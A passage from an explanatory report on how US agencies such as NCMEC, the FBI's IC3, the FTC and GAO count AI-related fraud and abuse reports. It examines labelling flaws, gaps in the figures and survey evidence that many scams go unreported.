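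The misunderstanding lasted for months. In September 2025, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025) cited a rise in AI-related reports, from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, as evidence of a sharp increase in crimes against children. The New York Times had already published a somewhat higher figure of 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those 485,000 reports and OpenAI 75,000, or about 94% between them.

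In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had scanned the data it used to train its AI models for matches with known abuse images of real children. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, which produced many false positives, so some of the files probably showed no abuse.

Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, put much of the blame on the reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for old images in training data, for new AI-generated images and for text requests that produced no image. A company could explain a report in a free-text box, but was unlikely to do so for 380,000 reports. NCMEC replied that it was rebuilding its reporting system to collect more detail. It added that companies decide what to report, and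 that Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their hash values. Amazon said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

Although the AI label that companies use was far too broad for counting reports, companies also failed to apply it to many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated, while companies had flagged just over 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

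Even a fall in the total would be hard to interpret. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved in early 2026. If Amazon now sends fewer but better reports, the number of AI-related reports could drop sharply without any change in what offenders do.

### Sextortion

In sextortion, an offender threatens to publish sexual images of a victim unless the victim sends money or more images. The offender no longer needs a real image. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude and the offender made a fake one to use as the threat. Under the Take It Down Act, threatening to publish a fake intimate image is itself a crime, with a maximum sentence of 18 months if the image shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor.

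Adults can report sextortion to IC3, and families of minors can also use the CyberTipline. IC3 received more than 75,000 sextortion submissions in 2025 and referred more than 5,700 that involved minors to NCMEC. These referrals are separate from the 5,700 reports that victims sent directly to the CyberTipline. NCMEC (2026) counted more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion of children and teenagers in 2025, up from more than 36,000 the year before. Because IC3 refers cases to NCMEC, adding the two organisations' totals would count some children twice.

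None of these totals separates fake images from real ones. IC3's AI descriptor depends on the victim mentioning AI, and a teenager who sent a real photo may not know whether the offender's other pictures are edited. The totals can therefore show that sextortion is growing, but not whether AI is causing the growth.

The harm can be severe even when nobody pays. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who took their own lives after financial sextortion. A victim who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988, the national crisis line, before filing any report.

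Scammers also target sextortion victims with a version of the recovery scam. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted a business that, according to the FTC (2026), misled victims into believing it would identify the criminals and end the threats. StopNCII, the CyberTipline and IC3 are free.

### When someone's face or voice deceives other people

Suppose a scammer takes videos from a nurse's Instagram account and uses her face in video calls with men he meets on dating sites. She may find out only when one of the men finds her real account and demands his savings back. She has lost no money, and the images aren't intimate, so neither the Kill Chain nor the Take It Down Act can help her.

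Her quickest remedy is to report each fake account to its platform as impersonation. Some platforms have a more specific route, such as YouTube's privacy complaint process, which covers AI-generated deepfake videos of the person complaining. Before reporting, she should save the address of each account and any messages from the men. With the men's permission, she could also pass on payment details that would help an investigator connect their cases.

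State law determines what the police can do. California and Texas, for instance, have made it a crime to impersonate a real person online to defraud someone. In 2024, Tennessee extended its law on the commercial use of a person's likeness to cover voices, so a victim there may be able to sue. Both prosecution and a lawsuit require somebody to identify the scammer, who may well be abroad.

The FTC's impersonation rule covers people who pose as a government body or a business. In September 2026, the agency asked for comments on whether to update the rule to address advertising systems that may spread impersonation scams, according to Newsroom America. Such a change might reduce fake celebrity advertisements, but it would do little to help someone whose face an impersonator uses in private calls.

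No US body counts people in the nurse's position. If the scammer deceives 40 men and all of them complain to IC3, the FBI will have 40 complaints and a total for the losses, but no record that the scammer used the same woman's face each time unless the men or the nurse supply her name. People whose voices are copied go uncounted too. The kidnapping caller apparently copied the voice of Del Mastro's daughter, but she lost nothing that a fraud form would record.

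## Who combines the reports in the United States, and how is AI counted?

Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's database, is the closest thing the United States has to a single collection of victims' reports. It combines the FTC's own reports with those from IC3 and dozens of other organisations, but the FTC does not appear to publish how many involve AI. The FBI published its first such count in April 2026, for IC3 complaints only. The federal government has no agreed total for scams of any kind, so nobody can say what share of American scams the FBI's figure represents.

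### What goes into Consumer Sentinel

The FTC has collected reports in Sentinel since 1997. In 2024 it received 6.5 million reports about fraud, identity theft and other consumer problems, which it sorted into 29 main categories, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024*. Of these, 2.6 million were about fraud. Fraud reports rose to 3 million in 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress.

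In 2024 the FTC itself, the FBI and the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that takes complaints about businesses, supplied over 75% of the fraud reports. The CFPB sent the most reports overall, but only 1% of the fraud reports. These figures come from *Consumer Protection* (2025), an audit of federal work against scams that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) did for Congress.

Contributors ask victims different questions, and some details disappear when the FTC combines the answers. The CFPB's form, for example, has no separate field for the amount lost. A victim can include the amount in her description of what happened, but Sentinel doesn't record it as a loss. When a contributor's categories differ from the FTC's, the FTC assigns each report to the closest FTC category. It has also started using machine learning to check the category against the victim's description.

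The FBI doesn't share IC3 complaints with the FTC if they are filed on behalf of a named business or referred to a field office. Officials told GAO that sharing business complaints, which include reports of ransomware and break-ins to company databases, could damage trust in the FBI. As a result, if an accounts clerk wires company money after a video call with a deepfake of her boss and names the company in her IC3 complaint, the FTC doesn't receive it.

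The mother in the invented bail case filed on her own behalf, so her complaint should reach Sentinel unless the FBI refers it to a field office. Sentinel may lack some of the complaints that the FBI thought deserved further attention. If she also reports to the FTC, Sentinel may contain two reports of the same $9,000 loss.

### Why GAO counts 46 contributors and the FTC nearly 180

GAO and the FTC both described Sentinel at a hearing of Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 25 March 2026. GAO's testimony, *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), gave the number of contributors as 46. The FTC said it received reports from "nearly 180 data sources".

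The figures differ because an organisation can contribute either by sharing complaints it has collected or by directing people to the FTC's reporting form. The FTC lists 44 organisations that share complaints, including IC3, the CFPB, Western Union and many state attorneys general. It lists another 148 that refer people to the FTC, including Apple, LinkedIn, several large banks and many courts and toll authorities.

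GAO counted the organisations that share complaints, and separately noted over 50 others that told people about the FTC's website. The FTC's total includes both groups. The FTC's current list has 192 organisations, but 17 of them joined in spring 2026, according to its newsletter. Without them the total is 175, which fits what the FTC told Congress.

The larger number overstates how much information Sentinel receives. When LinkedIn links to the FTC's form, more victims may report, but the FTC learns only what those victims know and doesn't get LinkedIn's own records of the scammer's account. Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union send reports directly. Together they sent 60,000 in 2025, equal to about 2% of the year's fraud reports.

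New data sources can also change the statistics. The FTC added 70 in 2025, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). Many were courts, which help it collect reports of scammers threatening people with arrest for missing jury duty. Others were toll authorities, whose customers receive fake demands for unpaid tolls. By autumn 2025, the FTC had 44 sources for toll scams, covering 34 states, according to *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). If reports of toll scams then rise, some of the increase may come from drivers who have just discovered where to report. The FTC also loses sources, such as the National Center for Disaster Fraud, a long-standing contributor that closed in 2026.

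### Who can search Sentinel, and what the public sees

Only law enforcement organisations can search the reports, but the term covers more than police forces. Any body that can bring civil or criminal cases, impose fines or revoke licences may apply for access, according to the FTC's *Privacy Act Statement*. Members must sign a confidentiality and data security agreement. The FTC says more than 2,000 US law enforcers have access, and it also shares the database with foreign agencies.

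Companies and charities that send reports cannot search the database, and neither can AI companies or academic researchers. For example, a money-transfer firm that suspects a ring of voice-clone callers can give the FTC its customers' complaints, but it cannot check whether people elsewhere have described the same script.

The FTC publishes totals for the public. It releases a data book each year, updates its online charts every quarter, and issues short articles called Data Spotlights about emerging frauds.

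### Does the FTC count AI?

The FTC's form has separate fields for the type of problem, the loss, the payment method and how the scammer made contact, and its published figures follow the same divisions. In 2025 people reported over 1 million imposter scams, in which the scammer poses as someone else, with losses of more than $3.5 billion. They reported losing $7.9 billion to investment scams. Text messages were the most common form of contact, while scams that began on social media caused the largest losses. The FTC also divides imposter scams by who was impersonated, and put losses to business impersonators at nearly $1 billion.

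None of these categories shows whether the scammer used AI. If a scammer uses a synthetic voice to pose as a bank's fraud department and persuades a customer to transfer her savings, the FTC can count the case as business impersonation, contact by phone and payment by bank transfer. Any mention of the synthetic voice would appear only in her written account.

Investigators with access could search those accounts for words such as "deepfake" or "cloned". The machine-learning tools that the FTC uses to check categories might do this on a larger scale. But when the FTC described the fraud trends of 2025 to Congress, it gave no count of reports containing such words. It mentioned AI mainly when discussing companies that lie about their AI products, including some that promised customers easy profits from them. Those companies advertised AI but may not have used it to deceive people.

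### Three agencies, three estimates

GAO found at least 13 federal agencies working against scams, each largely on its own. Eight take scam complaints from the public, and three (the CFPB, the FBI and the FTC) publish annual figures. None of the three published a total for scams, so GAO asked each for a 2023 estimate.

The FBI estimated that IC3 had received about 589,000 complaints related to scams, with losses of $10.55 billion. The FTC used three of its categories (imposters, lotteries and investments) and found over 280,000 reports that often involved a bank transfer to a scammer, with losses of more than $7.8 billion. The CFPB ran a text-analysis model on victims' written accounts and found 3,210 possible scams, but the model covered only payment apps, and the CFPB had no estimate of losses.

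These numbers can't be added together, because each agency counted something different and some of the FBI's complaints are also in Sentinel. FBI officials said that many people overstate their losses, by mistake or to get faster attention. The FBI's analysts adjust the losses that victims report, so its totals may not be comparable with those of an agency that accepts victims' figures.

The agencies don't agree on what a scam is either. The FTC uses "fraud" and "scam" interchangeably. The FBI generally calls it fraud when a criminal acts without the victim's authorisation and a scam when the criminal persuades the victim to pay or hand over information, but it sometimes mixes the terms. In 2023 a working group set up by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, defined a scam as "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain". None of the three complaint-taking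 agencies belonged to the group, and the government as a whole has not adopted its definition.

Even one agency's figures can be hard to compare from year to year. In its report for 2025, the FBI counted 452,868 complaints of "cyber-enabled fraud" and $17.7 billion in losses. That is 23% fewer complaints than in the 2023 estimate for scams, but 68% more in losses. The drop in complaints is probably due to a difference in what the categories include. Total complaints to IC3 rose over the same period, and the figure for cyber-enabled fraud appears to exclude phishing, since phishing is the FBI's largest crime type but is missing from its list of the five largest kinds of cyber-enabled fraud.

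FBI officials told GAO that IC3 could add a menu of scam types for victims to choose from, but that analysts would still have to check the answers. IC3 once had a menu of crime types, and the officials said people mostly chose the wrong type, which could send a complaint to the wrong investigators. Answers to a tick-box for AI would probably need checking too, since many victims can only guess whether a voice or message was synthetic.

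### Sixteen recommendations, all still open

GAO made 16 recommendations in April 2025, six to the FBI and five each to the FTC and the CFPB. The FBI rejected three of its six, and the FTC neither accepted nor rejected its five. As of July 2026, GAO still listed all 16 as open.

| What GAO asked for | The FBI's response | The FTC's response |
|---|---|---|
| A government-wide strategy against scams | Agreed to lead it, then paused the work in 2026 | GAO did not ask the FTC to lead |
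| More consistent data collection | Agreed, but is waiting for a bill on a central store of complaints | Called it difficult, and is reviewing how it fits contributors' data into Sentinel |
| An estimate of each agency's own scam complaints | Agreed, and now publishes a total for cyber-enabled fraud, which GAO does not accept as a scam estimate | Is reviewing its "fraud" and "other" categories |
| One national estimate, including unreported scams | Disagreed, because it would rather spend the money on disrupting criminals | Pointed to its existing estimates of all consumer fraud |
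| A common definition of a scam | Disagreed, because agencies have different legal powers | Said the Federal Reserve's definition does not fit its legal duties |
| A measure of whether anti-scam training works | Disagreed, because it sees no way to measure this | Surveys organisations that attend, and reports high satisfaction |

The CFPB did not comment on the audit before GAO published it. In October 2025 it said it would watch what the FBI, the FTC and others did before deciding whether to act, and that it needed agreed definitions first. It had told GAO nothing more by July 2026.

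The FBI told GAO that it had paused its work on the scam strategy to respond to an executive order of 6 March 2026. The order directed federal agencies to do more against cybercrime and fraud, and gave the FBI until July to write an action plan. In June the FBI said it was also waiting for legislation before working on a common definition. GAO replied that agencies can agree on a definition without a new law. That seems right, since the Federal Reserve's group wrote one without waiting for Congress.

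Agencies could use a shared definition for statistics and keep their own legal definitions. The objections to a shared definition still have some force, because one broad enough for every agency might be too vague for any of them to use in court, and the Federal Reserve's version, which requires an aim of financial gain, would exclude a fake nude made out of spite. The FBI's objection to a national estimate is weaker, because GAO asked it to take part in a joint estimate, not to produce one alone. The FTC has shown that an estimate is possible by putting all consumer fraud in 2024 at up to $195.9 billion.

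None of the 16 recommendations mentions AI. GAO asked for consistent data on the type of scam, the loss and the payment method, along with "other data fields, as appropriate". The agencies could carry out every recommendation and still not know how many scammers used AI.

### What earns a complaint the AI label

In 2025 the FBI applied its AI descriptor to 22,364 complaints, or 2.2% of those IC3 received. Losses in these complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of the total. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million (71%) of the $893 million.

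The FBI says that descriptors generally identify the medium or tool a criminal used, but any reference to AI qualifies a complaint for the AI descriptor. Suppose a man loses $50,000 on a website that promises an "AI trading bot" will double his money. If he describes the bot in his complaint, the complaint qualifies, even if the bot never existed and the scammer wrote every message himself.

Such cases could make up a sizeable part of the investment figure. The FBI attributes AI-related investment losses to fake videos of celebrities and to software that lets scammers hold thousands of conversations at once. It does not mention schemes in which AI is the supposed product. Only someone with access to the complaints could tell how many of the 4,356 labelled investment cases resemble the man's. The CyberTipline's "Generative AI" checkbox had a similar problem.

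The FBI's wording makes the label sound more certain in some places than in others. Its tables are accurately headed "AI References", but elsewhere it writes of scams "with a likely AI-nexus" and of business losses to scams "involving AI", although it gives no sign of having used a stricter test for those figures.

### The 8,868 complaints without a crime type

The FBI says analysts give each complaint one crime type before adding any descriptor. If so, the crime types in its AI table should add up to 22,364, the number of complaints with the AI label. They add up to 13,496, which leaves 8,868 labelled complaints, or about 40%, without a listed type.

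The table of losses has a smaller gap. The listed types add up to about $799 million, so some $95 million, or 11% of the total, is missing. That averages nearly $10,700 per missing complaint, so those complaints can't all be empty forms or cases in which nobody lost money.

Part of the gap is common to the FBI's data in general. In its table for all complaints, the listed crime types add up to 768,452 of 1,008,597 complaints, leaving 24% unaccounted for. But the gap among AI-related complaints is much larger, and the FBI explains neither.

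Unlisted crime types are an unlikely explanation, because the tables have an "Other" category for anything that fits nowhere else. Analysts may also never have classified these complaints. The FBI says they review complaints "as appropriate", which may mean that they skip some. If so, the AI label must have been applied some other way, perhaps by a keyword search, and the FBI's rule about the order of the two steps would not describe what happened. Duplicate complaints might also contribute, since the FBI removes duplicates from its losses as far as it can but warns that they may remain in its counts.

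Whatever the cause, the gap makes percentages from the table unreliable. Investment fraud is 19% of all labelled complaints but 32% of those with a listed type. There is no good reason to prefer either figure as a measure of how common it is among AI-related complaints.

### Where the label is common and where it is rare

With that caution, comparing the AI table with the one for all complaints shows which crimes most often carry the label.

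| Crime type | AI-labelled complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | Losses in labelled complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Harassment/stalking | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million |
| Confidence/romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Tech/customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million |
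| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
| Phishing/spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |

In phishing, a scammer sends messages that seem to come from a real company. In business email compromise, the scammer typically poses as a boss or supplier to get a payment. Language models are well suited to both, and the FBI says that chat generators can quickly write official-sounding emails. Yet these two crimes have the lowest shares in the table. The most likely reason is that a well-written email doesn't make its reader think of AI, while a fake celebrity video or an advertisement for a trading bot does. If so, the label reflects what victims notice more than what scammers use.

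The figure for romance scams also looks low. Gressel and colleagues found that romance-scam operations already used language models widely, but only 2.7% of complaints in the FBI category that covers romance scams carry the AI label. That category also includes family-emergency scams, so the comparison is rough.

The table also can't show how much money people lost to scams that used cloned voices. The FBI says victims claimed over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. It doesn't say how many people complained, or whether the sum includes calls by human mimics. Other crimes, such as fake orders from a company's chief executive, may also involve cloned voices.

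The FBI illustrates the employment figure with job applicants who use a fake voice in online interviews, usually to get into a company's network. But it defines employment fraud as a crime against people who wrongly believe that they have a job, so the losses of almost $13 million may have little to do with such applicants.

### Do AI scams take more money?

AI-labelled complaints involved an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, so it is weak evidence that AI makes scams more lucrative. Investment fraud, which costs victims far more than most other crimes, is much more common among the labelled complaints. Excluding investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for labelled complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

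Within investment fraud, the average loss is about $145,000 for complaints labelled as involving AI and $118,500 for all complaints. AI may have helped those scammers take more, but people who lost a lot may also write fuller accounts, which are more likely to mention AI.

About a third of the labelled complaints also mention cryptocurrency, and those account for $659 million, or 74% of the labelled losses. Across all IC3 complaints, the cryptocurrency share of losses is 54%. The $893 million therefore comes largely from complaints about cryptocurrency and investment schemes, and is a poor measure of losses from the family-emergency calls often used as examples in news stories on AI fraud.

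The age breakdown is another reason for caution. People aged 60 or over filed 3,143 of the labelled complaints and lost $352 million, or 39% of the labelled losses. But only 1.6% of all complaints from this age group carry the label, compared with 2.2% of complaints overall and 2.7% of those from people aged 17 or younger. The FBI's figures are consistent with scammers using AI less often against older people, but also with older victims being slower to suspect it or less likely to write it down.

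### Is $893 million a minimum?

The FBI applies the AI label if a victim's complaint refers to AI, without confirming that AI was used. Some news coverage overstated the resulting figures. For example, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million in investment losses as confirmed AI-assisted fraud.

The true total is probably higher than $893 million, because the AI label so rarely appears on crimes in which a machine could write the messages, but the FBI's data cannot prove it. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". It would be a guaranteed minimum only if every case counted were genuine, and the trading-bot example shows how other cases can be included.

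The FBI draws a similarly unsupported conclusion. It compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion that people lost to all investment fraud, and says the difference demonstrates "that many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That is probably true of many victims, but the difference would look the same if most investment scammers had used no AI. Showing that victims are missing it would require separate evidence of how often scammers use AI, such as from seized computers or interviews with scam workers.

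The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about 7.1 times the FBI's figure, and the group's estimate for all online crime exceeds the FBI's total by the same ratio. The group therefore seems to have applied one multiplier for unreported crime to all of the FBI's figures. That multiplier might be reasonable for online crime as a whole, but it doesn't correct errors in which cases are labeled as AI-enabled. It scales up the trading-bot cases along with the rest, and makes no separate allowance for people who reported a scam without knowing that AI was involved.

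The 2025 count also can't show whether AI fraud is growing, because there are no earlier counts to compare it with. In its three-year comparison of complaints from older people, the FBI marks the AI descriptor as "not captured" for 2023 and 2024. A higher figure for 2026 would be hard to interpret too, because scammers may have used AI more, victims may have become quicker to suspect it, or analysts may have become quicker to apply the label.

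## How much AI-enabled fraud never reaches these counts?

Judging by what victims tell pollsters, at least seven in eight scams against Americans never reach the FTC or federal law enforcement. The FBI's count also leaves out AI-related cases in which the victim files a complaint but doesn't suspect AI, or suspects it but doesn't say so. By a rough calculation, there is one AI-labelled complaint for every 80 scams in which victims believe AI played a part.

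### What victims tell pollsters

The best recent source on unreported scams is Gallup's *United States of Scams* (June 2026), produced with the Stop Scams Alliance. Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February, using a panel recruited mainly by dialling random phone numbers. The funders include JPMorganChase, Meta, AT&T, Match Group and the American Bankers Association's foundation. Some of them run the accounts and platforms that scammers use, so they have an interest in whom the public blames. The results are still unfavourable to them, since victims got no money back in two-thirds of the scams.

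Gallup told respondents that a scam happens when someone is "deceived into losing money". It excluded identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless somebody had personally tricked the victim. A fake call asking for bail money would count, but a fake intimate image or a scam that obtained only a password would not.

About 6% of adults said they had lost money to a scam in 2025, or 15.1 million people by Gallup's projection. Another 4% said it had happened to someone else in their household. Gallup then asked these 472 respondents about the most costly scam in their household that year.

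Two smaller surveys from 2026 asked similar questions about scams at any time in a person's life. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,133 adults, of whom 341 had given a scammer money or personal information. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026) reports that 38% of the 1,696 adults surveyed had lost money to fraud or had sensitive information misused.

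| Where victims reported | Gallup | AP-NORC | AARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card company | 55% | 58% | Not given |
| State or local law enforcement | 18% | 28% | 25% (local only) |
| FTC | 10% | Not separate | Not separate |
| Federal law enforcement | 7% | Not separate | Not separate |
| FTC or federal law enforcement | 13% | 15% | 14% |

The federal rates are very close, considering how differently the surveys define a victim. But all three surveys rely on people's memories, and they probably overstate how many victims reported. If 7% of 15.1 million victims had gone to federal law enforcement, it would have received more than a million scam reports from individuals in 2025. IC3 received about a million complaints of every kind that year, fewer than half of them about cyber-enabled fraud. Some victims may have gone to an FBI field office or another agency, and others may have misremembered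 whom they told. The 7% is also uncertain because it represents only about 33 of Gallup's 472 cases.

Studies that the FTC uses give lower rates. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024-2025* (2025) describes one that searched Consumer Sentinel for complaints from consumers affected by nine frauds the agency had prosecuted. The share who had complained to the FTC or another Sentinel contributor was 2.0% in cases with an average loss under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. Another study, which used FTC surveys, found that 4.8% of fraud victims said they had told a government body or a Better Business Bureau, though most of their losses were small.

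Many consumers in the nine cases may never have realised that a company had defrauded them, whereas everyone who described a scam to Gallup knew about it. The true rate for people who know that a scammer took their money probably lies between the two sets of figures.

### Why victims stay silent

Among victims who had not reported a scam, 75% thought reporting wouldn't get their money back and 64% thought it wouldn't stop future scams. Uncertainty about where to report was a factor for 58%. Gallup seems to have asked this only of victims who had told nobody, roughly a fifth of the total, so the answers may not explain why a larger group told a bank but no government agency.

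When asked about a hypothetical scam loss of $5,000, 65% of adults said they wouldn't know where to report it. In the AP-NORC poll, 55% were very or extremely confident that they could report a scam to a bank or card company, but only 25% felt that way about federal or state law enforcement. Nearly half trusted banks a good deal to help people who report scams, compared with 24% for federal law enforcement and 6% for social media companies.

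The victims who did report had reason to be sceptical about reporting, since 53% of them in Gallup's survey were dissatisfied with the outcome and 30% were satisfied. Satisfaction was 34% among those who had told a bank and 19% among those who had gone to the FTC or federal law enforcement, although the second figure is based on only 59 cases.

Some people are afraid to report. Scammers recruited a woman in her twenties through a fake secret-shopper job, and she told Gallup she had worried that she would face criminal charges for her part in it. The FBI says shame, fear and confusion often stop children from reporting sextortion.

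Victims are also more likely to report larger losses. They reported 3% of scams under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. Federal data would therefore miss most of the losses from a scam that took $100 from each of many people. The difference in reporting rates helps explain why the average IC3 complaint involves a loss of over $20,000, while the median loss in Gallup's survey was $500.

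### Why the dollar totals differ so much

Gallup estimates losses in 2025 at $68 billion, more than four times the $15.9 billion that The Spokesman-Review gave for losses reported to the FTC. Gallup multiplied the share of adults who had lost money themselves (5.8%) by the adult population (267 million) and the average loss ($4,371).

The average loss is the weak point in Gallup's estimate of the total. Of the scams, 56% cost $500 or less (Malek Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*), so a few very large losses pull the average far above what most victims lost. A slightly different set of respondents could easily have produced a much lower or higher average. Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

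The FTC started from reported losses instead and scaled them up. Its higher estimate for 2024 assumes that Sentinel captures 2.0% of the money lost by people who lose under $1,000 and 6.7% of the money lost by everyone else:

- $154 million ÷ 0.02 = $7.7 billion
- $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 = about $188 billion

The total, before rounding, is $195.9 billion. But none of the nine cases behind those percentages had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size make up 93% of the dollars reported to Sentinel. The FTC therefore made a second estimate of $31.3 billion, which assumes that everyone who lost at least $10,000 reported it. The two estimates differ by about $165 billion only because they assume different reporting rates for large losses, and the actual rate is unknown.

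Gallup's data provide a rough check on the FTC's two figures. If 20% of losses of $10,000 or more reached Sentinel, in line with Gallup's rate for scams of $2,000 and up, the FTC's method would give about $78 billion, close to Gallup's own total. This agreement is weak evidence, because the 20% is based on victims' memories and the two estimates cover different years, but it suggests that both of the FTC's figures are extremes.

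Two more estimates are broader. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) puts losses from fraud not involving credit cards at $100 billion, or $56 billion after victims recovered some of the money. That figure can include cases where nobody deceived the victim, such as when a thief copies a debit card. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the 2024 total at $119 billion or more by scaling up FBI figures that include losses by businesses.

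| Estimate | Year | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, lower | 2024 | $31.3 billion | Consumer fraud, if victims reported every loss of $10,000 or more |
| Federal Reserve, after recovery | 2025 | $56 billion | Fraud not involving credit cards |
| Gallup | 2025 | $68 billion | Adults deceived into losing money |
| Federal Reserve, before recovery | 2025 | $100 billion | Fraud not involving credit cards |
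| Consumer Federation of America | 2024 | At least $119 billion | Online scams and crimes |
| FTC, higher | 2024 | $195.9 billion | Consumer fraud, if few victims reported large losses |

### Can victims tell that a scammer used AI?

Victims told Gallup that 12% of their scams involved AI or a deepfake, while the FBI's AI label is on 2.2% of IC3 complaints. Much of the difference may be because Gallup asked about AI and IC3's form doesn't. IC3 complaints also include phishing messages, data breaches and other incidents that Gallup would have left out. Even if every labelled complaint concerned cyber-enabled fraud, only 4.9% of cyber-enabled fraud complaints would have the label.

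Neither figure measures how often scammers use AI, because people are bad at recognising it. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested listeners on real voices and AI copies of them. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment with English and Mandarin speech in which listeners did better, spotting deepfakes about 73% of the time. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

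People did worst in the test closest to a real scam. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some with AI voices and some with human ones. On average, they did worse than chance, often mistaking AI voices for human ones and vice versa. Many listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech software can now imitate.

Fake faces may be even more misleading. In earlier research, people rated AI-generated faces as more human than photographs of real people. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it, as they report in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Voice software has had more than a year to improve since then.

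During the call, a victim is frightened and has no reason to expect a fake, so she will probably do worse than the volunteers in these experiments. But afterwards she knows more than they did. The mother in the bail case, for example, can be sure the voice wasn't her son's once he has phoned from work. She still can't tell whether it was a clone or a human mimic, and news stories about voice cloning may well make her suspect a clone.

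Victims can miss AI that was used or suspect AI that wasn't, and these errors don't simply cancel out. The share of victims who report AI equals the share of scams that used it multiplied by the rate at which victims recognise it, plus the share that didn't use it multiplied by the rate at which victims wrongly suspect it. The table applies this formula to Gallup's 12%. The 60% rate comes from Barrington and colleagues, and the other rates are invented for illustration.

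| AI scams that victims recognise | Other scams in which they wrongly suspect AI | True share of scams using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 20% |
| 60% | 5% | 13% |
| 60% | 10% | 4% |
| 30% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 5% | 28% |

In the third row, four-fifths of the victims who report AI are wrong, even though victims wrongly suspect it in only a tenth of ordinary scams. The 30% rows may be more realistic for romance scams and phishing, where the AI mostly writes text. So Gallup's 12% is compatible with AI being used in either a small or a large minority of scams.

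Victims may also interpret the question differently. About 19% of the scams involved an investment opportunity, and someone who bought a fake "AI trading bot" could reasonably answer yes.

### From 15.1 million victims to 22,364 labels

With those doubts in mind, it is possible to make a rough estimate of how many AI-related scams the FBI's count misses.

| Calculation | Result | Main assumption |
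|---|---|---|
| 12% of 15.1 million victims | About 1.8 million AI-related scams | Victims' errors about AI roughly cancel out |
| 1.8 million ÷ 22,364 labelled complaints | About 80 scams per label | Both sources count the same kind of case |
| 7% of 1.8 million | About 127,000 expected complaints | AI victims report as often as others, and report to IC3 |
| 22,364 ÷ 127,000 | 18%, or roughly one in six | Each label belongs to one of those complaints |

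The first line also applies a percentage from one group to another. The 12% covers every scam that respondents described, including scams against other members of their households, while the 15.1 million counts only people who lost money themselves.

The third line is the least reliable. Gallup's 7% implies far more complaints than IC3 received, so 127,000 is probably too high. Applying the 12% directly to the 452,868 complaints about cyber-enabled fraud instead gives about 54,000 expected AI-related complaints, and as many as two in five of those would carry the label. The FBI may therefore be labelling a much larger share of the AI-related complaints it receives than the first calculation suggests.

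Victims of AI-related scams may also report more or less often than other victims. If they lose more money, they probably report more often, which would mean that the FBI receives more AI-related complaints that aren't labeled as such. Gallup's sample is too small to check whether reporting rates differ. If these victims reported at the same rate as other victims, only about four of the 472 cases would involve both AI and a report to federal law enforcement.

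The two sources also count different things. Gallup counted adults who lost money, and asked about one scam per household. IC3 counts complaints, which can come from companies, children, people abroad and people who lost nothing. One person may also file several. The labelled complaints include 2,527 about extortion, harassment or stalking, many of which would not meet Gallup's definition of a scam. Leaving these out would lower the 18% to about 16%.

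The ratio of 80 to one doesn't depend on Gallup's 7% reporting rate, but the split between unreported scams and unlabeled complaints does. At Gallup's rate, about one AI-related scam in 14 leads to a federal complaint, and one in six of those complaints gets the label. With IC3's own fraud total, only about one scam in 33 leads to a complaint, but two in five of those complaints get the label. In both versions, more cases are missed because victims don't report to the FBI than because their complaints lack the label. Both versions also leave out scams in which the victim never suspected AI, since the calculation starts with people who told Gallup they had noticed it.

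## What do banks and AI companies see, and whom must they tell?

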